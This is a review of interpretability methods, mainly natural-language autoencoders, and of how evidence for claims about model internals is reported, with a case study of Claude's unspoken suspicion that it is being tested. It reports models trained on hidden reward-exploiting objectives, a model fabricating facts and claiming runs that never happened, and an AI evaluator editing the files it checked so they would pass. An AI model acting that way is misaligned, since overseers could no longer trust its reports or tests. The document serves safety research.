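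The test may favour the transcript-only predictor. Opus 4.6 proposed the edits after reading transcripts and seeing the results of earlier edits, so the edits tend to involve causes that a reader of the transcript could think of. Causes outside the prompt, such as a quirk of training, are hard to test with this kind of edit. The highest possible score is also unknown, since some effects may be unpredictable without running the model. The test excluded tools that change a model's internal state, because using one would come close to running the experiment.

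They also looked for privileged access by training Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effect of edits on themselves and on each other. A model that could draw on its own internal state should have predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did after the same training, but neither did. Another team had found such an advantage with the same two models in a narrower test, so the question isn't settled.

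### Auditing games

NLAs have helped in an auditing game, a test in which an investigator must find a hidden behaviour that researchers trained into a model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, which grades a language model's responses during training. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found this objective, using SAEs, conversations that probed the model, and searches of the training data.

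Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained the same way. It was first trained on made-up documents about an Oxford study of 52 reward-model biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then trained to act on 47 of them. Their auditing agent had to discover that the model encoded the fact that its odd behaviors exploited these biases.

According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found NLA text that described this as a known reward-model bias.

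This is an improvement, though agents with NLAs still failed in at least 85% of these runs. NLAs also raised the success rate when agents could search all the training data. They gave no benefit when agents could search only the pretraining data, because a search for "reward model" found the fake documents almost immediately. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found. They mostly helped agents connect those habits to a common cause.

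The experiment by Li and colleagues raises a doubt about where the NLA's text came from. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the NLA on generic text, but its verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, which had learned from the fake documents. Perhaps the activation contained only "chocolate in a recipe", and the verbalizer added the rest from what it had learned from those documents.

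Two findings suggest that the activation contributed more than that. Mentions of reward-model bias were most common at the token that opens the assistant's turn, where earlier work had often found features for it. NLAs trained on a later layer never mentioned reward-model bias, though they did mention specific biases. If the mentions came only from the verbalizer's memory, the layer probably wouldn't have mattered so much. A better test would be to run this NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 reading the same text. If it still mentioned reward-model bias, the idea would be coming from the verbalizer.

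The distinction matters for a claim about what the model was computing when it wrote the recipe, but it may not matter to an auditor who only wants to know what the model learned, because the verbalizer's memory is a copy of the model's.

### Attributes that Qwen3-8B could not report

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model has but doesn't give when asked. They chose the age group of a blog's author, the period in which someone wrote a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. They asked Qwen3-8B to identify each attribute, using 32 wordings of the question. The prompt contained either the text itself or only NLA descriptions of a few of Qwen's own activations from that text.

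For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text. This is quite strong evidence that the descriptions contained something Qwen couldn't readily produce from the text. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone than Qwen was with either source, so whether an explanation adds anything depends on the reader. An auditor with access to Opus would do better to give it the essay than to give Qwen the descriptions.

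It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from reading activations. The verbalizer is a copy of Qwen that was first trained on summaries written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which may have taught it to comment on things that Qwen normally leaves out. The right comparison would be a copy of Qwen with similar training that reads the text instead of an activation.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLA text reveals why a model gave a wrong answer. They showed Qwen 31 multiple-choice questions, marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. Sometimes the mark changed Qwen's answer to the last question, and sometimes Qwen would have given the same wrong answer without it. A judge read an NLA description of the final mark and had to decide which had happened. The scores improved early in training, but further training had no effect, and neither did changes to the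 method that helped on most of their other tests.

In a third test, a broken tool made a clerical task impossible, and Qwen invented the missing fact without admitting it. The NLA text sometimes contained phrases such as "mock license records". The judge saw signs of fabrication in only about 1% of descriptions from transcripts where Qwen hadn't made anything up. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers didn't use this test to compare NLAs. Someone reading the whole transcript could also have seen that the tool had failed.

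### Why the results conflict

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the auditing games are easier because researchers implanted the behaviours. Training a model narrowly on one quirk tends to leave traces of it in the activations, even on unrelated prompts. In the Taboo game, a good strategy is to look for a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation but is active at the start of the model's turn. That strategy fails when the cause of a behaviour is an ordinary part of the prompt, such as a parameter name. The NLA's text may well mention the name, but it also mentions much else from the prompt and doesn't indicate which part caused the behaviour.

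This explanation fits the results, but it may matter less whether someone implanted the behaviour than whether the text lacks the relevant concept. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was unintentionally trained to answer English prompts in Russian. The NLA text gave a useful clue by mentioning Russian before anything in the prompt plausibly suggested it. CHIVE contains few cases like this because it explains behaviour through edits to the prompt.

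The tools may also be better at finding what a model represents than what caused its behaviour. In a test similar to the one with the marked answers, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether NLAs could report if the marks in a transcript pointed to correct answers. This is a fact about the text, and NLAs became better at reporting it during training. But whether a mark changed the model's answer depends on what the model would have answered without it. An activation comes from the prompt the model received, so it may contain little information about other prompts. Bazzani and Mossing consider this a possible reason for their flat scores. Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the information is missing or current tools fail to extract it.

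Karvonen and colleagues tested whether NLAs are needed even for suggesting causes, as opposed to choosing between them. They took four case studies from the NLA paper, including the Russian replies and the planned rhyme, described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without mentioning the cause, and asked for five guesses. For every behaviour, the cause suggested by the NLA was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The researchers already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier, and four cases are very few. The result still suggests that plausible causes are easy to produce and that working out which one is right is harder.

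Auditors who read NLA text for signs that a model suspects a test usually want to know whether the model represents the idea of a test when nobody has mentioned one, and whether the suspicion is why it behaved well. The first question resembles the Taboo game, where tools of this kind have had some success. The second resembles the questions in CHIVE, where none of these tools helped.

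## Reporting and reproducibility

Karvonen and colleagues found that NLAs made no difference on average, and they published one case in which an NLA misled Claude and one in which it helped. Either case alone would have given a false impression of the overall result. Readers can judge how typical a striking case is only if researchers also report the rest of their results, and surveys of NLG papers show how much researchers leave out.

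### What NLG papers left out

For *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation*, Schmidtová, Mahamood and colleagues (2024) read 110 papers from two 2023 conferences and analysed the 102 that evaluated a system. They counted 634 uses of automatic metrics, under 283 different names. In 486 cases (77%), the paper gave no reason for choosing the metric. In another 65, the only reason was that earlier work had used it. In five, the paper said that the metric was known to agree with human judgement.

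The papers also omitted the details of how they computed the metric for 57% of the uses at one conference and 66% at the other. These details can change the score. Suppose a system writes "It fires on Monday." and the reference is the same but without the full stop. Three of the system's four tokens match if the program keeps the full stop attached to "Monday", and four of five match if it counts the full stop as a separate token. BLEU was still the most popular metric, and most papers that used it didn't say which version they had run.

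Fifty-three papers reported both automatic metrics and a human evaluation, but few compared the two, so readers of most of them couldn't tell whether the metric agreed with the raters. An older validation study is a poor substitute for that comparison, because BLEU's agreement with people varies so much between similar tests.

These counts are approximate. When six of the researchers annotated the same four papers, they agreed only moderately on most questions, and they later revised the question about implementation details. The survey's percentages for human evaluation also match a total of 104 papers instead of 102. Readers can notice this slip only because Schmidtová and colleagues printed the counts.

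More than 70% of the papers came with code, though nobody had required it. But about half of these releases had no installation instructions, and the annotators could match at least half of the paper's experiments to a script in only about a third of them. Eighteen papers linked to missing code, and 13 of those had authors from industry.

Details missing from a paper are hard to recover later. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), a report from the ReproHum project, found that only 13% of the human evaluations it considered were practical to repeat and had enough obtainable information. Reiter's *Unresponsive Authors and Experimental Flaws* (2023) reports that most authors were unable or unwilling to supply details. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a study of the limitations that NLP researchers report in their own work, found that only 181 papers (1.13%) mentioned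 a reproducibility gap. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021) found that NLG papers tend to underreport the mistakes their systems make.

### A datasheet for human evaluations

After Howcroft and colleagues' 2020 survey of human evaluations, some NLG researchers designed a standard form for describing them, the Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS). The version in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* (Shimorina and Belz, 2022) has 29 questions about the experiment and 17 more for each quality that people judge, so a study of three qualities needs 80 answers. The questions include how the researchers sampled the texts, what definition of "fluency" the raters saw, and how many points the scale had.

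*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) splits some of the broader questions. Researchers now state separately whether the evaluators were domain experts, whether they were paid, whether the researchers knew them, and whether any of them were also authors of the study. For Anthropic's evaluation-awareness grader, the answer to the last question would be yes. Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before the experiment, as part of preregistration, so that nobody can quietly change the design after seeing the results.

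Early users found most of the form straightforward, but filling it in took considerable work. Shimorina and Belz point out that authors do this work mainly for the benefit of later researchers, so they will tend to avoid it unless a conference requires it. Belz and Thomson say that the effort falls substantially with practice, but three years after the 2022 version they wrote that publishing very little detail was still the norm.

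A version for explanations of model internals would need a few more questions, such as which neurons or tokens were eligible, how the researchers chose among them, and whether raters saw passages that fit a description but didn't activate the feature.

### How an omitted detail changes a result

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner et al., 2026) describes a project in which an AI agent studied how a model predicts acronyms. The agent reported a score of 0.66 for the circuit it had found, but a second agent that repeated the evaluation got 0.72. The original code had used only the first 20 examples. The agent's report didn't mention this, and the human expert who checked the project missed it. Using only those examples lowered the score, so the selection didn't flatter the result, but readers of the report couldn't have known that 0.66 came from only 20 examples.

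The choice of score can matter more than the choice of examples. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical audit of a study that claims to have found the components a medical model uses to label heart attack symptoms as urgent. The study measures only the probability of the word "urgent". Suppose the model gives 20% to "urgent", 20% to "not urgent" and 60% to other words, and that restoring one component changes these to 40%, 40% and 20%. The probability of "urgent" has doubled, but the model is no closer to choosing it over "not urgent". A score based on the difference between the two labels would show no effect.

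Unreported runs can also inflate a result. If a method's score averages 0.70 and varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best of five runs will average about 0.76. Reporting only the best run makes the method look better than a rival that averages 0.73. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the random draw of examples can affect description scores more than the type of SAE does. Lan and colleagues note that SAEs trained with different random seeds can produce different features, so a carefully explained feature may not appear in the next training run.

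The choice of which explanations to display can hide how often a method's explanations are wrong. The table below compares a paper that shows three explanations drawn at random with one whose researchers read 50 and picked three good ones. It assumes that each explanation is right or wrong independently of the others.

| Share of explanations that are right | Chance that three random ones are all right | Chance of finding at least three right ones among 50 |
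| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.1% | 89% |
| 30% | 2.7% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 21.6% | over 99.9% |

Three correct examples hand-picked from 50 explanations are almost no evidence that a method usually works. If the three were drawn at random, they would be fairly strong evidence against a success rate of 10% or 30%. Readers can't tell which happened unless the researchers report how many explanations they read and how they chose the examples.

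### Selected examples in genomics

Selective display is easiest to measure when researchers know the right answers, as they sometimes do in genomics. Researchers in that field train neural networks to predict, for instance, whether a protein will bind to a piece of DNA, then use interpretability methods to score how much each letter of the DNA contributed to the prediction.

For *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a Gemini model to extract details from 3,575 papers that mention interpretability methods. In the extracted data, 86% of the papers used a single method, and nearly half checked the results by eye. Most reported one to three cases in which the method's output agreed with known biology, typically without saying whether the researchers had looked at any others. One author checked the model's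 answers for 100 papers and agreed with 98% of them. The search terms were broad, though, and interpretability was probably a side issue in many papers.

Zhou and colleagues then tested five methods on five proteins whose binding sites are known from experiments. For each piece of DNA, they measured how much of the stretch that a method scored highest overlapped the true site, from 0 to 1. CTCF, which has a long and distinctive binding site, was an easy case, and on one of their models every method had a median overlap above 0.5. For two harder proteins, SP1 and TBP, most scores were close to zero. Successes were still easy to find, so a paper that showed a few chosen examples could have made a method that usually failed look reliable.

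A method may miss the binding site because the model relies on something else. SP1, for example, binds in regions rich in the letters G and C, and a model could learn to recognise the region instead of the site. Zhou and colleagues therefore masked the letters that each method ranked highest, but predictions for SP1 and TBP stayed high. Either the methods missed what the model relied on, or masking didn't remove it.

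These methods score letters instead of writing paragraphs, so the percentages don't carry over to NLAs, but the recommendations do. Zhou and colleagues want authors to report results for the whole test set and to explain how they chose any examples they show and how typical those examples are.

### What interpretability papers disclose

An explanation such as "this head copies names" is a causal claim, and experiments support it only under certain assumptions. Suppose researchers replace a head's output and the model's answer changes. This is evidence about the head's normal role only if the replacement didn't activate a pathway that is usually idle. Explanations of SAE features similarly assume that the features are units the model uses. Leask and colleagues (2025) cast doubt on that assumption when they found that about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller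 one trained on the same model.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, checked ten papers and found that none had a section stating its identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions elsewhere, and four stated none explicitly. Eight relied at least partly on a score, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, without clearly separating it from the assumptions behind the causal claim. Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

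One person coded all ten papers, and some of the judgements are debatable. The four papers coded as stating no assumptions include two well-known SAE papers and Huang and colleagues' study of OpenAI's neuron descriptions. Lin and Liu write that Huang and colleagues assumed single neurons were appropriate causal units. That seems harsh, since Huang and colleagues reported finding no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

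A larger audit of 30 papers adds less than it appears to, because its two coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic publication details. They again found no dedicated section, but an abstract can't contain one. The coders also agreed only weakly (κ = 0.26) on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu acknowledge that neither sample can show how common the problem is.

The well-known papers on free-text explanations look better on more basic details. Each item on this short list appears in at least one of them:

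| Detail | An example of a paper that gives it |
| --- | --- |
| Sampling of units | OpenAI published descriptions of all 307,200 neurons, including the many with low scores |
| Prompts | Paulo and colleagues printed a sample scoring prompt with worked examples |
| Judge version | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues named Claude Haiku 4.5 as the model that checked claims against the source text |
| Number of raters | Gur-Arieh and colleagues used six students to rate descriptions and three to validate the judge |
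| Uncertainty | He and colleagues gave a 95% interval for a comparison of automatic scores |
| Failures shown | Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pointed out the "white jacket" that their NLA invented |

A paper can include all six and still omit something a reader needs, such as the four counts behind the 97% agreement between Anthropic's grader and its researchers. Naming the judge model may not be enough to let others repeat a study, because a company can change or withdraw the model.

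A project's code can reveal problems that its paper doesn't. Bai and colleagues built an evaluator on Claude Code that reruns experiments and completes a checklist. They tried it on 30 interpretability projects, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure.

That figure is weak evidence about human research in particular, and it rests on a strict rule. An item passes only if it passes in all three runs of the evaluator, and a project fails if any item fails. If the evaluator wrongly failed an item in 2% of runs, with independent errors, a flawless project with five items would fail 26% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁵). One of the items checked for repeated code, which doesn't stop anyone from reproducing a result.

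One human-written project presented a method for erasing a concept from a model, but its public code omitted the experiments testing whether attacks could defeat it. Another included a notebook that wouldn't open. An AI agent wrote that its results strongly supported a circuit that retained −4.2% of the original performance.

Human experts checked the same projects and found 87 failures. The evaluator found 67 of these and reported 51 that the experts had missed, though some of the disagreement was about repeated code. Versions that couldn't run the code agreed with the experts only about 45% of the time, compared with more than 80% for the full evaluator. The experts averaged 2.2 hours per project, which helps explain why peer reviewers seldom do this. The evaluator also needs monitoring, because in early tests it sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, and the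 researchers had to restrict its access.

### Continuous review and its cost

Useful checks of published explanations already exist, but many are in forum comments and social media threads, where someone who reads only the paper won't find them. Lan and colleagues mention one about the GPT-2 circuit that completes a sentence with "Mary". A researcher retested the circuit with a stricter method and recovered only a fraction of the effect that the original paper's measure had suggested.

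Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and other findings too small for a paper, and comment on any claim at any time. Recurring lessons would become guidelines, which users could challenge with evidence. The platform would also record what each claim depends on and warn the claim's followers if any of that turns out to be flawed. For example, if someone found a serious error in the evaluation-awareness grader, the platform would warn everyone following a claim based on the grader's 26% figure for SWE-bench Verified.

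The proposal faces the same incentive problem as the datasheet. Lan and colleagues hope that public portfolios of reviews and credit for partial results will attract people, but they acknowledge that the platform doesn't yet have the active users it needs. Commenters also need access to the systems they would test. Outside researchers could study confabulation in the NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, but not in the one for Claude Opus 4.6.

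A more basic objection is that heavier reporting would slow a field that is still exploratory. Methods change quickly, so rules written now may suit techniques that people soon abandon, and researchers may avoid unusual ideas that don't fit the rules. Lan and colleagues reply that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision, and that general techniques such as activation patching are likely to last.

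The objection is reasonable against an 80-question form for a first look at a new method. It is much weaker against asking researchers how many explanations they read and how they picked the ones in the paper, which they can answer in one sentence if they kept count. Reporting failures can also speed up exploration. For example, Karvonen and colleagues disclosed their failed overnight optimisation, so the next team can try something else.

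## What evidence a safety-relevant explanation claim should carry

How much evidence a claim about a model's internals needs depends on how the claim will be used. Suppose an NLA's text describes a model as suspecting that it is being tested. An auditor could treat this as a reason to read more transcripts, report it as a finding, or cite it when the developer decides whether to release the model. If the text is wrong, reading more transcripts wastes an afternoon, but citing it in the release decision could contribute to the release of an unsafe model.

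### Published proposals for testable claims

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that the field relied too heavily on intuition and that this had already led to misleading conclusions. They asked researchers to start from intuition but turn it into a clear hypothesis that an experiment could refute.

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) sorts interpretability claims by what could refute them. Mathematical analysis can refute a claim that a model has a formal property, and a benchmark can refute a claim that a certain kind of model can't do a task. A user study can refute a claim that a person can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. This last claim is closest to what a free-text explanation offers its reader.

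Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, want claims to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. In their example, a translation model makes "the doctor" masculine in Spanish, and a neuron controls this choice. Every doctor in their toy training data is a man and every man is a doctor, so "this neuron fires for doctors" and "this neuron fires for men" fit the data equally well, but only the first suggests that the model infers gender from profession. Testing the neuron on a sentence about a male nurse could distinguish the two explanations.

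Barez and colleagues propose a protocol that covers a whole study. Researchers define the model, layers and behaviour in advance, choose baselines, and repeat the analysis with different seeds and settings. They then report the failures as well as the results on five dimensions, including stability and causal validity. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any pass mark may be arbitrary and that a full evaluation requires a lot of resources.

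Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, does set a pass mark, for evidence that companies might file with regulators. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of the system. Mahale asked whether two competent analysts with the same tool would file the same statement about how GPT-2 small completes a sentence with the right name. The study combined options for seven analytic choices, such as the metric and the size of the circuit, all taken from published code. A fixed program then turned each resulting circuit into a statement about which layers did most of the work and how many components were involved. The evidence passes if

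π* ≥ 1 − α,

where π* is the share of analyses that give the most common statement and α is the disagreement a regulator would tolerate.

Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. The most common statement credited the early layers, and its share was 0.41, below the 0.80 required by even the loosest tolerance. The second most common credited the late layers. Two analyses picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time.

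Some of this disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and dropped size from the statement, the figure fell to 27.1%, against 38.2% for random circuits. The study covers one small model and one task, and it weights every combination equally, although analysts would surely prefer some to others. The rule also tests only agreement, so a false statement could pass if every analysis produced it. But a statement that changes with ordinary choices of settings is poor evidence for a regulator, whichever version is true.

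### Requirements for each use

Šekrst and Geld's rule comes close to a standard that depends on how an explanation is used, since it requires an intervention test for audit records but not for exploratory work. The table extends this idea. The second column gives the failure that each requirement guards against, and the third gives the least demanding use that needs it. Those assignments are inferences, as is anything the last column doesn't credit to a published proposal.

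| Requirement | Failure behind it | Needed from | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the quality and the kind of claim | NLG papers used more than 200 terms for what raters judged | Hypothesis | Published: Shimorina and Belz |
| Disclose failures and how examples were chosen | A method that is usually wrong still yields a few good examples | Hypothesis | Published: Barez and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues |
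| Give the score beside an explanation-free baseline | Simple rules outscored models that had read the descriptions | Audit finding | Published: Chen; Barez and colleagues ask for baselines generally |
| Test rivals that differ in one claim | Changing one claim barely affected an NLA's reconstruction | Audit finding | Published: Denamganaï |
| Validate the judge on similar items and give all four counts | High agreement can hide a grader that finds no positive cases | Audit finding | Inference, though Calderon and colleagues published a test for judges |
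| Run a causal or behavioural check | A description can predict when a neuron fires and miss what it does | Audit finding | Published: Šekrst and Geld |
| Give the uncertainty, including the effect of other reasonable settings | The random draw of examples can change a score more than the type of SAE does | Audit finding | Published: Mahale; Barez and colleagues |

A hypothesis needs little evidence because a separate check will decide whether it is right. For example, Opus 4.6 sometimes kept giving the answer 48 when its own working had produced 24. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already guessed that it had memorised maths problems with wrong answers, and they used NLAs to investigate. Checking the training data can settle a guess like that. An auditor deciding whether to follow such a lead needs to know what it claims and how often the same method produces false leads.

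An audit finding needs more evidence because readers will take it as a fact about the model. The evidence also has to be about the finding itself. Rival explanations that change only that one claim are useful because they test its exact wording. If the finding is "the model suspects a test", a good rival is "the model recognises an exam question".

A release decision concerns how a particular model will behave, which suggests three further requirements, all of them inferences. The evidence should come from the version to be released, since an earlier snapshot may differ. It should show that the internal state it describes affects behaviour, because a state that doesn't is no reason to delay or approve a release. And if finding no bad sign counts in the model's favour, someone has to measure how often the method misses a real problem. Suppose an NLA reveals a hidden motive in 20% of the transcripts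 where the model has one. An auditor who reads ten such transcripts would still have an 11% chance of finding nothing (0.8¹⁰).

### The evaluation-awareness case

The finding that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so is a good case for applying these requirements, because the researchers tested it in several ways and published the details. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader flagged the NLA text at any of 50 random tokens. A separate grader checked whether the model had voiced a suspicion in its own text. The researchers varied three things that should affect the model's suspicion.

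1. **Tests and real use.** They compared seven alignment evaluations and nine capability evaluations with internal coding transcripts and with conversations from users who had agreed to share data. They also included user traffic flagged for harmful content or attempts to bypass safeguards. This is a harder comparison because such traffic can look like an alignment test.
2. **Steering.** They subtracted the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a matched prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing. They then added the difference to the model's internal state at every layer, or subtracted it, on six evaluations.
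3. **Realism edits.** Claude rewrote the user prompts of eleven evaluations to look like real requests. The system prompts stayed the same, since many of them described tools that the tasks needed.

The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's output never expressed a suspicion. The grader flagged two of the 50 coding transcripts from real use. Steering towards awareness of testing raised the measure on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. The realism edits lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven, though the researchers say several of the differences are within noise.

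The researchers also reanalysed older runs from the Opus 4.6 audit, which had steered the model away from awareness at increasing strengths on nine alignment evaluations. Six were near zero before steering, so they could hardly fall. The other three fell steadily.

Steering leaves the prompts unchanged, but the researchers add the vector to the same activations that the NLA reads. A rise in the NLA's references to testing therefore shows that it reports the vector when it is present, but not that the state was there beforehand. The fall in these references when the researchers removed something is better evidence about the original state. However, what they removed may represent the prompt's resemblance to a test and not the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

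### How much the counts can support

The researchers use the coding controls' rate, 2 of 50 or 4%, as an approximate noise floor. Its exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 13.7%, so the 5% line is well within the uncertainty about the controls. If an evaluation also had 50 transcripts, the grader would have to flag at least 10 for the difference from the controls to be significant at the usual 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The 26% rate for SWE-bench Verified would meet that standard, but a 6% rate would not, although it might stand out against ordinary user conversations, where the rate was below 1%.

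Both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations, so the NLA may have correctly described their topic. Without them, the count is 0 of 48, and the upper bound of the interval is still 7.4%.

The rule that any one of 50 tokens can flag a transcript also magnifies small errors. If the NLA and grader together wrongly flag 0.1% of tokens, and the errors are independent, the share of transcripts they wrongly flag is

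1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

An error rate of one token in a thousand is therefore enough to make about 5% of transcripts appear to show awareness when there is none. Errors probably cluster within transcripts, since a verbalizer that misreads a passage at one token may misread it at others. The same number of errors would then fall in fewer transcripts, which would lower the figure.

The number of tokens also affects which evaluations cross the threshold. Under the same assumption, 4% of transcripts corresponds to about 0.08% of tokens, and 26% to about 0.6%. The table applies those token rates to smaller and larger samples.

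| Tokens per transcript | Coding controls | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 50 | 4% | 26% |
| 200 | 15% | 70% |

SWE-bench Verified stays well above the controls in every row, but the figures "26%" and "above 5%" depend on a choice that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call arbitrary. They claim only that the measure rises and falls with the model's belief that it is in a test, and they warn that a measure of 20% doesn't mean the model believes this 20% of the time.

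People agreed with the grader on 97% of the 186 explanations they checked by hand, but that sample is far too small to establish an error rate near 0.1%. Even if the grader had made no false alarms on 186 negative explanations, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.6%, which would flag 55% of transcripts. The controls provide better evidence. The grader flagged none of the 2,400 explanations from the 48 unflagged coding transcripts, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary coding work is probably below about 0.13%, again assuming independence.

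### A suspicion that the NLA missed

The blackmail test was the only evaluation on which the model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. It is also the closest the study has to a set of cases with known answers, and on it the NLA measure gave a lower figure than simply reading the model's text.

Sampling explains some of the gap. The responses ran to thousands of tokens, and if the suspicious passage takes up 1% of a response, 50 random tokens will miss it 61% of the time. But the researchers also found that explanations at tokens right next to the passage didn't mention a test, so the NLA can miss a suspicion that the model is about to write down or has just written down. This makes a low reading poor reassurance, but does much less to undermine a high reading as a warning.

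### Whether the suspicion affects behaviour

Someone deciding whether to release a model wants to know whether it behaved well because it suspected a test. Anthropic examined this during the audit by suppressing the model's representations of evaluation awareness. The model's system card, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while results on other evaluations changed little.

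Anthropic gives two interpretations. The model may be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than its test results suggest. Or noticing that a request looks like a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use. thezvi says this shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to suppress the representations on real misuse attempts that the model didn't appear to take for tests. If the model cooperated more there too, the second interpretation would be more plausible.

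In this experiment, researchers suppress a state and observe the behaviour, so they don't need the NLA to run it or interpret the result. For a release decision, this evidence is more relevant than the NLA text.

### Which requirements the case meets

| Requirement | Met? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Named quality | Mostly | The measure has a definition, but the paper moves between representing a test and believing in one |
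| Explanation-free baseline | Partly | There are controls from real use, but no score for a reader who sees only the transcript |
| One-claim rivals | No | No test separates "suspects a test" from "recognises a test-like format" |
| Validated judge | Partly | Agreement was high, but without the four counts |
| Causal or behavioural check | Yes, with limits | Steering changed the readings, and a separate experiment changed some behaviour |
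| Uncertainty | Partly | The researchers admit noise and the arbitrary 50-token rule but don't show results under other rules |
| Disclosed failures | Yes | They report the blackmail result and explain why the measure isn't calibrated |

The missing baseline would be easy to add. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that one could ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer NLAs because a model answering that question can put together clues it hadn't noticed while responding, and because a deceptive model might lie. These are good reasons not to replace the NLA with the question, but the comparison should still be included, particularly when some NLA text names the benchmark, as a reader familiar with SWE-bench might do from the prompt.

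The case supports an audit finding that NLA text from Opus 4.6 referred to testing more often on several evaluations than in ordinary use, and that these references changed as expected under steering. It doesn't support an estimate of how often the model believed it was being tested.

### How system cards word such findings

The NLA paper's abstract mentions "cases where Claude believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated", but the discussion of results claims only a directional relationship.

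Wording in Anthropic's system cards varies in the same way. In June, the executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stated that the model sometimes takes destructive actions for a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". "Indicate" is suitably cautious, but "aware" is a strong word for what a method found in the activations. Anthropic did report the right kinds of check for a related finding, that the model thinks about graders. Such awareness was lower in real use, and steering against it changed how the model communicated in coding tasks.

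Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) relies on NLAs more directly. A Claude-based investigator used an NLA to read transcripts and look for places where the model's internal state differed from what it wrote. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns, which people reviewed. The card presents ten patterns and describes most of them without hedging. According to one description, the model "thinks the environment is fake", believes the request is a test of whether it will refuse, and complies anyway.

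The two worked examples are more careful. In one, the model spent many simulated months supporting a user who had become dependent on it, and behaved well. Anthropic writes that NLA explanations "suggested the model viewed the conversations as a graded exercise", and quotes some of the explanations. Much later, the model briefly considered in its reasoning whether the scenario was a role-play or a test, which gives the explanations some independent support.

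In the other example, the model rewrote a computer opponent for a browser game and reported that the second version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no tools for running code. The NLA text at those tokens described an invented experiment. The transcript already shows that no experiment took place, so the NLA adds only the claim that the model represented this fact as it wrote. A test would be to let the model run the game with a working tool and apply the NLA to the same sentence. If the text still described an invented experiment, the original reading would be little evidence for that claim.

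The investigator worked on transcripts that Anthropic's monitoring had already flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. The section doesn't report how many times any pattern appeared, how often the same procedure would report it on ordinary transcripts, or how often the procedure would miss it when it was present. Anthropic concludes that the patterns resemble those in earlier models and that none indicates a significant misalignment concern. This may well be true, and the card also contains a great deal of behavioural evidence. But the conclusion is a reassurance in a document that accompanies a release, and the NLA evidence for it lacks both of these error rates.

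*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a LessWrong critique, makes a similar complaint about another card. It argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, partly because the evaluators come largely from the same model family and may share assumptions. Anthropic has measured one such bias. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards bad behaviour, by about 0.1 points out of 10, when told that the transcript came from Claude. The effect is small, but the test can't detect mistakes that Claude makes regardless of the stated author.

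Developers can word their claims better without running new experiments. For the browser game, Anthropic could write: "The model reported runs that never took place. NLA text at those tokens described the results as invented. We have not tested whether the model represented them that way." Readers would then know that the first sentence is based on the transcript and the second on the NLA.

### When no ground truth exists

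Researchers can meet most of these requirements even though nobody can look up what a model believes or intends. They can still report a baseline, an interval and the failures. Predictions can also fail without ground truth. If NLA text had mentioned tests more often after the realism edits, that would have counted against the interpretation.

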